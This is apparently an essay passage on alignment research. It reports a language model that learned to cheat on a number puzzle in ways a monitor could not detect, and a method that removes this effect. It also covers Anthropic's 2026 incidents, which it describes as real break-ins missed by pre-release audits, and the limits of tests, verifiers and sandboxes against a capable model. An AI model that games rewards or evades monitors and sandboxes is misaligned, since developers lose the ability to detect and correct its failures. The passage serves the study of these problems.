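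Ward and colleagues tested a very similar case with a number puzzle. The model, Qwen3-8B, had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it could cheat in three ways, only one of which the monitor could detect. After training with a penalty, the model never used that method, but it cheated in a way the monitor couldn't detect on about 26% of attempts. Developers relying on the monitor would have concluded that the cheating had stopped.

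Training a model against a detector can push the remaining failures into places the detector can't reach, so the detector becomes less useful the more developers rely on it. Searching for software bugs doesn't have this problem. Fuzzing Firefox doesn't move the bugs it misses, and OpenBSD's 27-year-old flaw stayed where it was until a better tool came along.

Ward and colleagues propose a way around the problem. They add two new sets of neurons to the model. When the monitor flags an attempt, training adjusts only one of the two sets, which the researchers delete at the end. The reward for cheating stays the same, so training doesn't push the model toward kinds of cheating that the monitor misses. In the number puzzle, deleting the neurons cut all kinds of cheating to nearly zero, and the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

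The reinforcement learning experiments used models of up to 8 billion parameters, much smaller than leading commercial models, and the researchers designed the monitor's blind spots themselves. In the number puzzle, the method also relied on separate training tasks on which cheating was impossible. Zeng and colleagues' results suggest that such tasks are hard to build.

In another of Wentworth's examples, someone uses an AI to design a cheap home fusion generator, which works perfectly, but never thinks to ask whether people could turn it into a bomb. Testing doesn't help, because the generator passes every test they think of. Formal guarantees have the same problem, since a verifier checks only the properties that somebody has written down. Wentworth adds that, in alignment, "figuring out what we want is itself a central problem".

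Anthropic's experience in 2026 fits his concern about hidden failures. Anthropic later wrote in its assessment of the incidents that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for those behaviours and renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward them. Iteration worked as intended here, but the company learned what to test for only after real break-ins.

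Automating the research could make such errors harder to notice. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that automated research could look convincing and still contain mistakes that neither people nor AI systems spot, even if no AI is trying to sabotage it. Much of alignment research involves judgements that are hard to check. Chen, Wen and Kirchner avoided such judgements by choosing failures that already had benchmarks, and they acknowledge that their results may not extend to work without them.

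Wentworth's argument therefore applies most strongly to training away failures, where the fix can hide the symptom. It also applies to graders when nobody knows that a grader is faulty. It applies less to isolation, because a sandbox can contain a failure that nobody has thought of, and can give developers another attempt after a failure that would otherwise have been irreversible. But the sandbox has to work the first time, against a model that may be better at finding holes in it than the people who built the sandbox.
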